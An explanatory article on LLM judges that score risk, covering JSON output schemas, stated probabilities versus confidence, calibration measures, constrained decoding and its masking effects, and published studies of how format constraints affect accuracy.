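# Risk Scoring by LLM Judges: Output Schemas, Stated Probabilities and Short Rationales

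## What an LLM risk score is and what its output record contains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM judge is an LLM that reads an item and instructions for assessing it, then returns a verdict or a score. In risk scoring, the item describes a situation, such as a payment, a merchant or a login, and the score expresses how likely or how serious some harm is. Other software usually reads the result, so the judge returns a record in a fixed format. A common format has three fields: a risk level, a probability between 0 and 1, and a short written reason called the rationale.

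The practice grew out of chatbot evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Risk scoring is a harder test because a judge scoring a login has to estimate a fact, whether somebody stole the account, while a judge comparing two chatbot answers only has to match human taste.

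*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers both uses: R = P(X, C). X is the item or items being assessed, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), P is the model's evaluation, and R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. In risk scoring, X is usually a single item and R combines several kinds of result.

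Uses of LLM risk scores vary. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at the payments company Visa had five models describe merchant risk at five levels, with a rationale for each. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test set for environmental law enforcement, includes a task in which a model reads material on public sentiment and reports whether there is a risk, its level and the evidence for it. In medical research, *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests whether models can rate a study's "risk of bias", the danger that flaws in its design distorted its result.

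### A login alert and its record

Take an invented case. At 03:12 a company's monitoring system raises an alert. An employee's account has just logged in from a country new to that account, on a device the company does not recognise, after four failed password attempts. An LLM judge reads the alert and returns this:

```
{
  "risk_level": "high",
  "probability": 0.80,
  "rationale": "Login from a new country on an unrecognised device, after four failed password attempts."
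}
```

The record is written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that nearly every programming language can read. A schema defines the record's fields, their types and their permitted values in machine-readable form. Here the level must be low, medium or high, the probability must be between 0.00 and 1.00, and the rationale can have at most 30 words. The probability is that of account takeover, meaning that someone other than the owner controls the account. An investigation can later establish whether this was true, and nobody could check the probability without such an outcome.

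The level determines where the alert goes (a high one might wake an analyst), the probability sets its place in the queue, and the analyst can compare the rationale with the alert. Unless the schema's designer adds a rule to keep the three consistent, a record with a level of "low" and a probability of 0.95 would be valid.

### Three failures that "hallucination" blurs

People tend to call anything wrong with such a record a hallucination. At least three different things can be wrong with it.

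The receiving program cannot use output that breaks the schema, such as a level of "severe", a probability of "80%" in quotation marks, or a missing bracket at the end. These errors happen when the format is only requested in the prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether a range of models could return a simple JSON verdict. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) reliably put the requested JSON somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned the JSON and nothing else. Large, expensive models could also make errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, left out closing brackets and put stray spaces into field names. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, between 1.2% and 3.8% of the output from two older judges was in the wrong format, and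 none of GPT-4's was.

A fabrication is a concrete value or statement that no evidence in the input supports. For example, if the model had added to the rationale above that the login came from "an address on a known botnet list", the record would still parse, even though the alert contains no such information.

An unsupported judgement is a score that the evidence does not justify, even if every stated fact is true. Suppose the alert reports only an unrecognised device, and the judge returns "high", 0.90 and "Login from an unrecognised device." The format is valid and the rationale is true, but the score is unsupported because people often buy new phones, and the chance of takeover given only a new phone is far below 90%.

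In a related case, *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* required the model to name the sentences that justified its rating. In one example, the model correctly rated the risk of bias as low but cited sentences 5 and 6, when only sentence 3 supported the rating. The benchmark counts this answer as an evidential failure because the cited and correct evidence did not overlap, even though the input did justify the label. A test that compared only labels would have given the answer full marks.

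People use "hallucination" for different failures. OpenAI uses it for malformed output in the documentation of *Structured Outputs*, a feature that holds a model to a schema. The documentation says developers need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value", where an enum is a closed list of permitted values such as low, medium and high. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for detecting hallucinations, defines them as false or misleading content, which is much closer to fabrication. A supplier can therefore truthfully promise to stop hallucinations in OpenAI's sense, and a buyer can mistake this for a promise that the rationales will be true.

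The failures also differ in how hard they are to find. A parser catches malformed output immediately. To catch a fabrication, a person or program must compare the record with the alert. To catch an unsupported judgement, a reviewer also needs some idea of how often an unrecognised device means a stolen account, and neither the record nor the alert contains that figure.

### The chance of the event and confidence in the verdict

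The number in the record can also be confused with the judge's confidence that its own verdict is right, which many LLM judges return on the same scale. In the login example, 0.80 is instead the probability that someone else controls the account.

The probability of takeover and the judge's confidence in its verdict can differ widely. If the judge's verdict is "no takeover" with 90% confidence, the probability of takeover is 0.10. A program that stored 0.90 in the probability field would send a login the judge considered harmless to the top of the queue. When the verdict is one of three levels, a judge might put the probability at 0.50 because the evidence is mixed, yet be almost certain that "medium" is the right label.

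Published systems use scores from 0 to 1 to mean different things. The LLM judges in the package by Bouchard and colleagues score how likely an answer to a question is to be correct, using two, three or five levels or any value from 0 to 1. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses "risk score" for the risk that the judge has erred. The score combines up to three signs of trouble: how ambiguous the preference is, how uncertain the individual judges are, and how easily small changes to the input change the verdict. Each sign z is rescaled to a common range from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the values 1 − z. For signs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, these values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is about 0.34, so the score is about 0.66. The score is relative and is used to rank verdicts for automatic acceptance or human review, so 0.66 does not mean a 66% chance of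 error.

Some records hold two such numbers. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. For most of the problems, an LLM judge checks an answer against one criterion at a time and returns an explanation, a score for how fully the answer meets the criterion, and a confidence from 0.0 (the score is a guess) to 1.0 (certain). The pipeline multiplies each score by its confidence and averages the products over all the criteria, so a fully met criterion with a confidence of 0.5 contributes as much as a half-met criterion with full confidence. That may be acceptable in a benchmark that averages many judgements, but in a risk queue it would rank a grave but uncertain alert as low as a mild and certain one, even though the uncertain alert probably needs human review more.

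### How to tell whether the probabilities are any good

Once outcomes are known, stated probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the alerts scored 0.80 should turn out to be takeovers. Discrimination is how well the scores rank takeovers above harmless logins. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen takeover has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless login, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random order.

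Two other figures recur in the literature. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It groups cases into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

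Suppose the judge gives ten alerts a score of 0.8 each, and six of them turn out to be takeovers. Each takeover contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each harmless login contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80, so the Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. If the judge had given all ten a score of 0.6, the total would be 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 and the Brier score 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap, 0.8 − 0.6.

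The remaining 0.24 comes from the judge giving every alert the same probability. A judge that distinguished between the cases could get below 0.24 even with poorly calibrated probabilities, as the last row shows.

| Scores for the ten alerts | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 for all | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 for the six takeovers, 0.45 for the four harmless logins | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

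The judge in the middle row is perfectly calibrated on these ten alerts, but its scores are useless for deciding which to open first. The judge in the last row ranks the alerts perfectly, though its probabilities are not nearly extreme enough to take at face value. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, so it helps to know which property a study measured.

Ten cases are also very few. Even if a judge's 0.8 were exactly right in the long run, six or fewer takeovers would occur in ten cases about one time in eight. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

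### What users claim for the fixed record

OpenAI promises developers that a model under a schema will not omit a required field or use a value that isn't permitted. Researchers who run judges at scale want the same guarantee for the sake of measurement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same task, recommends that every future benchmark with LLM judges enforce a schema when it extracts verdicts, because parsing free text had made a fault in one judge's text generation look like a trait of the judge. The fault came from an unusually low limit on reasoning, so this is weak evidence of how often schemas are needed, but the recommendation is sensible.

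Patel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the fixed record improves the judgement itself. Their judges must return an exact JSON structure, which removes parsing failures and, they write, also mitigates "known biases in LLM judges, such as verbosity and positional bias". Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, and positional bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). If a schema did reduce these biases, it would improve the judgement as well as the format of the output.

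They cite Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, for this claim, but the paper does not support it. It studies only positional bias and does not test schema enforcement. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions, then swapped the order of each pair and asked again. When the two chatbots were close in quality, ChatGPT's result changed with the order on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37. This bias appeared even though the prompt already prescribed a format (a first line with only two scores, then an explanation) and told the judge not to let the order matter.

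Wang and colleagues improved agreement with the human majority by having the judge write its evidence before the scores, sampling several such judgements, and averaging over both orders of the answers. Agreement rose from 52.7% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. Human annotators then took over the fifth of the cases where the verdicts were least stable, which raised agreement to just over 70% for both judges, about the level of a single human annotator. These results come closest to supporting the GIM paper on the order of the fields, since its record also puts the explanation first. But a prompt can ask for that order without a schema, and a schema can put the score first.

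The GIM paper's comparison of judges cannot show the effect of the structured call, because all five judges used it and there was no unconstrained group for comparison. Even with the same structured call, the judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points. Positional bias might also be low in that pipeline for other reasons. The judge grades one answer at a time, so there is no pair of answers to swap. It also reasons before it answers, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance barely depends on position once models produce a long chain of reasoning first, although it tested language models in general, not judges.

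*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of verbosity bias varies by model. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judge models favoured the longer one, Claude slightly favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. It seems unlikely that one output format would correct errors in opposite directions. This evidence does not prove that schemas have no effect on bias, but the GIM paper claims an effect and cites a source that did not test for it.

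### The opposing suspicion

The contrary view is that a tidy record makes matters worse because it hides the absence of evidence. If the company's log feed broke and the login alert arrived with only a username, a person would send it back. A judge bound to the schema would still have to supply a level and a probability, and a record with "medium" and 0.50 would look exactly like one based on a full alert. The rationale could state that there was nothing to go on, but this would not change the alert's place in the queue, which is sorted by probability.

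A developer described a similar problem in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, after getting output full of default values such as 1970. According to a reply, the request had contained no user message or task, so the model had nothing to extract and filled in the fields anyway. The reply advised allowing a second type of record, such as "insufficient_info", that software could detect. The thread shows that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

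An LLM can also write a well-formed risk rationale from very little input. The models in the Visa study by Wang and colleagues received a public table of merchant category names and no data on any merchant or transaction. Their rationales still describe fraud, refunds and disputed payments at every risk level in confident, professional prose. General knowledge may well be enough to rank casinos as riskier than grocers, but the rationales read as if they were based on account records.

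The suspicion also applies to the GIM record. Under its instructions, the judge should return a score of 0.0 both when it lacks the information to decide and when the answer does not meet the criterion at all. The confidence field cannot separate the two cases in the final average, because zero times any confidence is zero.

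## How schema enforcement works and what it guarantees

Whether a schema can hide missing evidence depends on how software enforces it. An LLM writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program called the decoder picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the decoder can pick.

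### From schema to token mask

Before the model writes anything, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines what can follow the part of a record written so far. Anthropic, which offers constrained decoding for its Claude models, says that compiling the grammar slows down the first request with a new schema. It keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

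The decoder checks the grammar at every step. Suppose the judge has written the record as far as the opening quotation mark of the risk level. The decoder finds the tokens that could lead to "low", "medium" or "high" and masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalisation), and picks a token from the result. For brackets and required field names, the grammar usually leaves only one possible text, so the model's probabilities mainly affect the values.

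Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule as a formula. Without their extra term for any reasoning the model has already written, it is:

P_C(s_t | x, s_<t) = P(s_t | x, s_<t) × 1[s_t ∈ V_C(s_<t)] / Z_t

Here x is the prompt, s_<t is the text so far, s_t is a candidate for the next token, and P is the model's own probability. V_C is the set of tokens that the constraint C allows at this point. The term in square brackets is 1 for tokens in that set and 0 otherwise. Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

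Suppose the model is scoring a login alert with little detail. At the risk-level field, it assigns a probability of 0.55 to "unclear", 0.25 to "medium", and 0.10 each to "low" and "high" (treating each word as one token). The schema forbids "unclear", so Z_t is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.45. The probability of "medium" rises to 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and "low" and "high" rise to about 0.22 each. The decoder will most likely write "medium", and the record won't show that "unclear" originally had the highest probability.

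The mask removed a probability of 1 − Z_t, or 0.55, which measured the judge's doubt. A developer who runs the decoder could store this figure, but it is not part of the record. Without the mask, the judge would have written "unclear" in more than half of its runs, the parser would have rejected those records, and somebody could have looked into the cause. Enforcement here turns malformed output into an unsupported judgement that no parser will catch. Adding "unclear" to the permitted levels would let the judge record its doubt, although Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues found in *CLAIMDB* (2026) that models differ widely in how readily they use such a label.

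Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. This is because masking divides the probability of a permitted answer by Z_t at each step, and Z_t is never above 1. If "medium" is right for the sparse alert, the mask raises the judge's chance of being right from 0.25 to 0.56. If "unclear" is the only defensible answer, the mask cuts that chance from 0.55 to zero. Nguyen and colleagues expect their condition to hold in most practical cases, where the constraint fixes the format and leaves the answer field free. A closed list of risk levels restricts that field, so the proof is less reassuring for risk scoring than for, say, arithmetic.

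### Masking one token at a time

In the login example, the mask removed everything forbidden in a single step. Values that span several tokens can go wrong in another way. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call token-by-token masking myopic because the decoder blocks tokens that would immediately break the grammar, but doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete a valid record after each token it allows.

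Suppose a different schema permits the levels "low", "high" and "not_applicable". For one alert, the model would write "not enough information" 60% of the time and "not_applicable" 2% of the time. Both begin with the token "not", which therefore has a probability of 0.62. The decoder allows "not" because a permitted level begins with it. Once the decoder picks "not", the grammar permits only "_applicable" next.

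| Level | Model's own probability | Token-by-token masking | Sampling among valid levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| not enough information | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| high | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.325 |
| not_applicable | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A level with a probability of 2% becomes the most common result, and an alert that needed more information is queued as if the risk question did not apply to it.

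The last column shows what happens if the decoder keeps the model's relative probabilities for complete, valid outputs and discards everything else. Lee and colleagues write this target as:

p_GAD(x) ∝ p(x) × 1[x ∈ L(G)]

Here x is a whole output and L(G) is the set of outputs the grammar G allows. This target divides the probability of every valid level by the same total, 0.40. Token-by-token masking instead divides each level's probability by the totals along its own path. Those totals are 1 for "low" and "high", but at the second token of "not_applicable" the total is only 0.02 / 0.62, or about 0.03, so masking multiplies that level's probability by 31.

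Grammar-aligned decoding (the GAD in the formula) methods try to correct this distortion. An exact correction would require calculating, at every token, how much of the model's remaining probability leads to a valid ending. There are usually too many endings to add up, so practical methods estimate this amount from samples. Lee and colleagues mention adaptive sampling, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, and several Monte Carlo methods, which rely on repeated random draws.

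Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding would not recover the uncertainty in the login example. It corrects only the relative probabilities of permitted outputs, so it would still forbid "unclear" and give "medium" 0.56. Lee and colleagues attribute only a minor part of the accuracy loss they measured to the distortion it corrects. For a short scoring record, a designer can avoid much of that distortion by choosing level names that don't start the same way as a probable but forbidden answer.

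### Asking, retrying and constraining

The simplest way to impose a schema is to describe it in the prompt, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Providers first added settings that guaranteed less than full schema enforcement. OpenAI's JSON mode, released in 2023, made models more reliable at producing valid JSON but did not restrict them to particular fields or values. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) presented Structured Outputs as the solution to this limitation.

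Developers can also check each output after generation and ask the model again if the output fails. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied this method with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema in the prompt. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and rules, validated the output. If validation failed, the pipeline sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

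Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% passed. With the baseline schemas, the failure rate across all attempts, including retries, ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verma also ran some models on two variants of the schemas, and 948 of 973 runs across all versions finished all three steps. Retrying is therefore enough to complete most runs, although Haiku needed more than nine attempts per completed run, compared with three for a run without failures.

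Similar failure rates had different causes. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself instead of a filled-in record. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed because the model had wrapped its JSON in a code fence, the markup that displays text as code in a chat window. Verma removed the fence from all 681 fenced outputs, but only 48.0% then passed. Most of the others had a text field over its length limit, which the original error message had not mentioned.

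Like a risk-scoring record, Verma's schemas set numeric ranges, and the last step required a numeric confidence to agree with a verbal category, much as a risk level should agree with a probability. Verma classed no failure as a range violation and found no disagreement between fields, although outputs that failed earlier checks never reached the agreement test. If this carries over to risk scoring, probabilities outside the permitted range will be rare, and the common fault will be a rationale that exceeds its word limit.

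Constrained decoding avoids retries for ordinary format errors by preventing them during generation. But OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing, so the receiving program still needs to handle invalid records, even if they are rare. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a closed list, so a program that compares risk levels should ignore case.

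Turning on the feature can change the prompt as well as the decoder. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the request) to explain the expected format. Comparing results with the feature on and off therefore tests the combined effect of the extra instructions and the mask.

Rules that link fields are harder to enforce. Verma says a decoder cannot enforce checks for agreement between fields, because they have no counterpart in JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. That is true of checks written as arbitrary program code, but a designer can enforce some agreement by defining a separate record type for each risk level, with its own short list of permitted probabilities. The "low" record might permit only 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. This would rule out "low" with 0.95, but it would not show whether the level or the probability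 was wrong.

A schema fixes the form of an output, but the text under review can still influence the value. Al Masoud and colleagues review attacks on judges that exploit this influence.

### How a numeric bound reaches the decoder

A grammar constrains characters, so a compiler has to turn a numeric bound into rules about digits. For a probability with two decimal places between 0.00 and 1.00, the rule is "0." followed by any two digits, or "1.00". Once the model has written "1.", the decoder allows only zeros. A range such as 0.15 to 0.85 needs more cases, because the allowed second decimal digit depends on the first.

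Not every provider enforces numeric bounds during decoding. JSON Schema expresses these bounds with the keywords "minimum" and "maximum", which Anthropic's decoder does not support. A developer who sends them directly gets an error. Most of Anthropic's software helpers remove the bound from the schema and write it into the field's description, where the model can read it. Some helpers then check the finished record against the original bound. AWS also lists both keywords as unsupported in the structured outputs of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies.

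It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google enforce numeric bounds. OpenAI promises that output will follow the developer's schema, but supports only part of JSON Schema. dottxt, a company that sells its own structured-output software, lists both keywords as supported by OpenAI and by Google's Gemini, but "supported" could mean that the decoder blocks forbidden digits or only that the service accepts the keyword. A developer can test this by setting a maximum of 0.30 and prompting the model to return 0.90. If the model returns 0.90, the decoder does not enforce the bound. If it never does so over many trials, enforcement is likely.

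If a provider ignores numeric bounds but accepts a fixed list of allowed numbers, as Anthropic does, a designer can list 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The decoder can then enforce the range, but the scores are coarser.

Checking a bound after generation is sometimes safer than enforcing it during generation. Suppose the schema requires a probability between 0 and 1, but a judge is about to answer on a scale of 0 to 100 and write 15, meaning 15%. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the decoder would allow the "1", since 1 is a permitted probability, and then block the "5". The recorded value would be 1 or 1.0, which means certain takeover. A check after generation would have rejected the 15. This is the same token-by-token failure that produced "not_applicable" above, but it is harder to notice in a numeric field because the result looks ordinary.

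### What repairs do to the scores that remain

Many pipelines repair or discard bad records before anyone analyses the scores, and each method leaves its own mark on the data.

Clipping replaces an out-of-range number with the nearest permitted one. If the permitted range is 0 to 1 and a judge returns 85, 15 and 2 as percentages, clipping turns all three into 1.00. This erases their ranking and moves two probably harmless logins to the top of the queue. If the login scored 15 proves harmless, its contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 1. Dividing by 100 would fix these three numbers, but a returned value of 1 could still mean either 1% or certainty.

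If the pipeline repeats the same prompt until an output passes, the accepted outputs follow exactly the distribution that grammar-aligned decoding tries to approximate. In the "not_applicable" example, this takes 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 attempts on average, which is practical for a short record. Retrying becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare. In the login example, where 45% of outputs are valid, about 9% of alerts would fail four times in a row (0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09).

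Retrying still replaces "unclear" with "medium" in most cases, but it also produces a count of failed attempts, which is worth storing because a high count is a sign of doubt. If the pipeline adds the error message to the prompt after a failed attempt, as Verma's did, the accepted scores come from a mixture of prompts. A judge may choose among the other levels differently when its prompt says that "unclear" is forbidden.

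Dropping bad records biases the scores if some kinds of case fail more often than others, and Verma's data suggest that they do. Of the 25 unfinished runs, 24 came from Haiku, and in all 24 the same text field was too long on every attempt. If complicated alerts need longer rationales, a length limit will tend to remove them.

Suppose 100 alerts include 20 complicated ones, of which 10 are takeovers, and 80 simple ones, of which 8 are takeovers. If half of the complicated alerts fail and are dropped, including five takeovers, the takeover rate falls from 18% to 14% (13 in 90). Measuring calibration on the remaining 90 gives a figure for a different mix of cases, and no analyst will see the five dropped takeovers. Sending failed records to a person, with the raw output attached, avoids both problems.

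### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often output in the right format contains the wrong values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each returned value with a reference answer. The 5,324 records came from Wikipedia passages (5,000), scanned documents (209) and meeting recordings (115). The models received every record as text, so their ability to read images or understand speech did not affect the results. The meeting results exclude one model because the transcripts were too long for it.

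The benchmark's two main figures are the JSON pass rate, which is the share of outputs that parse and fit the schema, and value accuracy, which is the share of reference values that the model reproduced exactly. Over the whole benchmark, every model had a JSON pass rate above 84%, and the best reached 99.3%, but none had a value accuracy above 80.4%. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the much longer meeting transcripts. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age group as 15 to 35, but a model returned a fabricated range of 25 to 35 in a valid format.

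The gap between the two figures exaggerates how often models get facts wrong. Value accuracy requires an exact match, so "First of December" counts as an error when the reference is "December 1st", and a correct list in a different order also lowers the score. Records that break the schema score zero on value accuracy, even if their contents are right.

This last rule led Singh and colleagues to overstate one result. They conclude that 17% to 31% of values on the Wikipedia passages are wrong "despite valid structure". The 31% is for GPT-OSS-20B, and about 14% of that model's outputs had an invalid structure. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its JSON pass rate gives an estimate for valid records alone, though a rough one, because the benchmark also gives zero to some valid records with too many missing or extra fields. By that estimate, about 15% to 24% of the values in valid records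 are still wrong.

For most of these results, the schema appeared only in the prompt. To find out what enforcement in the decoder adds, Singh and colleagues reran three models on the 115 meeting transcripts and asked the provider to enforce the schema. The last column below applies the same division to their results.

| Model | JSON pass rate, prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy, prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy among valid records (approximate) |
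|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

With enforcement, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, nearly all because of a change in how many records were invalid and automatically scored zero. Among valid records, the values were about as accurate with enforcement as without it. This is consistent with the masking formula, since the mask removes few wrong answers in free-text fields.

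The test is too small to settle the question. It covers three models, two of them from Google, and one kind of source, and it reports no margins of error. GPT-5.4's lower pass rate reflects a difference of about seven records. Oddly, no model reached 100% with enforcement on. Singh and colleagues do not explain this, though they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some long records. The team also has a commercial interest, since its members use interfaze.ai addresses and a model called Interfaze-Beta came sixth of the 21 models ranked.

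A larger limit for risk scoring is that the benchmark tests extraction. Each text contains the right answer, and the model has to find it and copy it into the correct field. A login alert does not contain the probability of takeover, so the benchmark's error rates are more informative about the facts a judge might put in its rationale than about the probability it states.

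## Whether format constraints make the judgement more or less accurate

Scoring risk requires an LLM judge to reason to an answer rather than copy one, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether a required output format makes that reasoning harder.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer: requesting a format such as JSON in the prompt, switching on JSON mode, and letting the model answer freely, then converting the answer in a second step. They tested five models on school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and keeping track of shuffled objects.

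Some models were much less accurate when they had to answer in JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of the mathematics problems in free text, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 29.9% in JSON mode. On the last-letter puzzle, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 65.4% in free text to 0.7% in JSON mode. With the two-step method, most models lost almost no accuracy.

Part of the loss in accuracy came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every last-letter response, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) traced a similar fault in Gemini to Google's software library, which sorted field names alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". After Castillo renamed the answer field "solution" and improved the prompts, Gemini scored 81.3% on the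 last-letter puzzle with an enforced schema. In the login record, alphabetical order would put the probability before the rationale.

Malformed output explains another large loss. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on mathematics fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and about 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses overall. Their argument fits the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made almost no parsing errors, but not this result for Claude 3 Haiku.

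In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Kurt replied for dottxt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, that the prompts were not comparable. In one of the recorded runs, the free-text prompt included a description of the expected answer format, while the JSON-mode prompt had an instruction to "use the tool" but no mention of JSON or the fields. He also questioned the use of a second LLM to extract answers from free text. The measured accuracy of free text depended heavily on the extraction method. On one set of responses from Llama 3 8B, a strict search pattern gave a score of 35%, the second LLM gave 57%, and a looser set of patterns gave 61%.

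Kurt then gave Llama 3 8B the same JSON prompt for the last-letter puzzle with and without enforcement. The model scored 77% with enforcement and 73% without. That is a difference of about six answers out of 150, so the test shows no sign of harm but is weak evidence of a benefit. dottxt also has a commercial interest in the result.

Castillo's rerun did not explain why Gemini did worse with an enforced schema than in free text in five of six comparisons. Three of the gaps were below 1.5 percentage points, but the two on shuffled objects were about 8 and 11 points. Castillo had moved the schema from the prompt into the model's settings for these runs, so either the changed prompt or the changed decoder could be responsible.

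### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They define the "format tax" as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in a required format. Each model answered the same questions in free text, with a prompt that requested a format, and with such a prompt plus constrained decoding. The difference in accuracy between the first two conditions measures the effect of the request, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of constrained decoding.

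The experiments covered six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. A correct answer counted even if the record around it was malformed, which removes the parsing problem that had confused the earlier dispute.

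Format had a statistically significant effect in at least one condition in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for the open-weight models. In 36 of those 39, the effect appeared with the prompt alone. The decoder was involved in 15, including three where the effect appeared only with the decoder. The average loss was 3.9 points from the prompt and a further 1.6 from the decoder.

The averages for JSON, the format of most scoring records, show the same pattern:

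| Condition (six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks) | Valid JSON | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| JSON requested in the prompt | 65.0% | 56.4% |
| JSON requested and enforced | 96.2% | 54.3% |

Enforcing the output format made far more records usable but lowered accuracy by about two points. Most of that loss appeared when the prompt merely asked for JSON, before any enforcement. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not remove it.

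Newer commercial models behaved differently. When a format was required but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average than in free text, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The three newer models also maintained their performance when the provider enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether training on structured output explains this, because the companies do not publish enough about how they built the models. Four small or fast models from three companies are also weak evidence about commercial models in general.

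Enforcing a format during decoding can also greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points under enforced XML but by less than 3 when the prompt merely requested XML. Under enforcement, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and grammar, its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and the skill did not transfer to other grammars.

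### What the proof about masking covers

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking cannot lower the chance of a permitted correct answer extends the masking formula from one token to a whole answer. It keeps the prompt x, the expected format and the reasoning R already written the same. Let Y* be the correct answer, made up of tokens s*₁ to s*_T. Without a mask, the probability of writing it is the product of its token probabilities:

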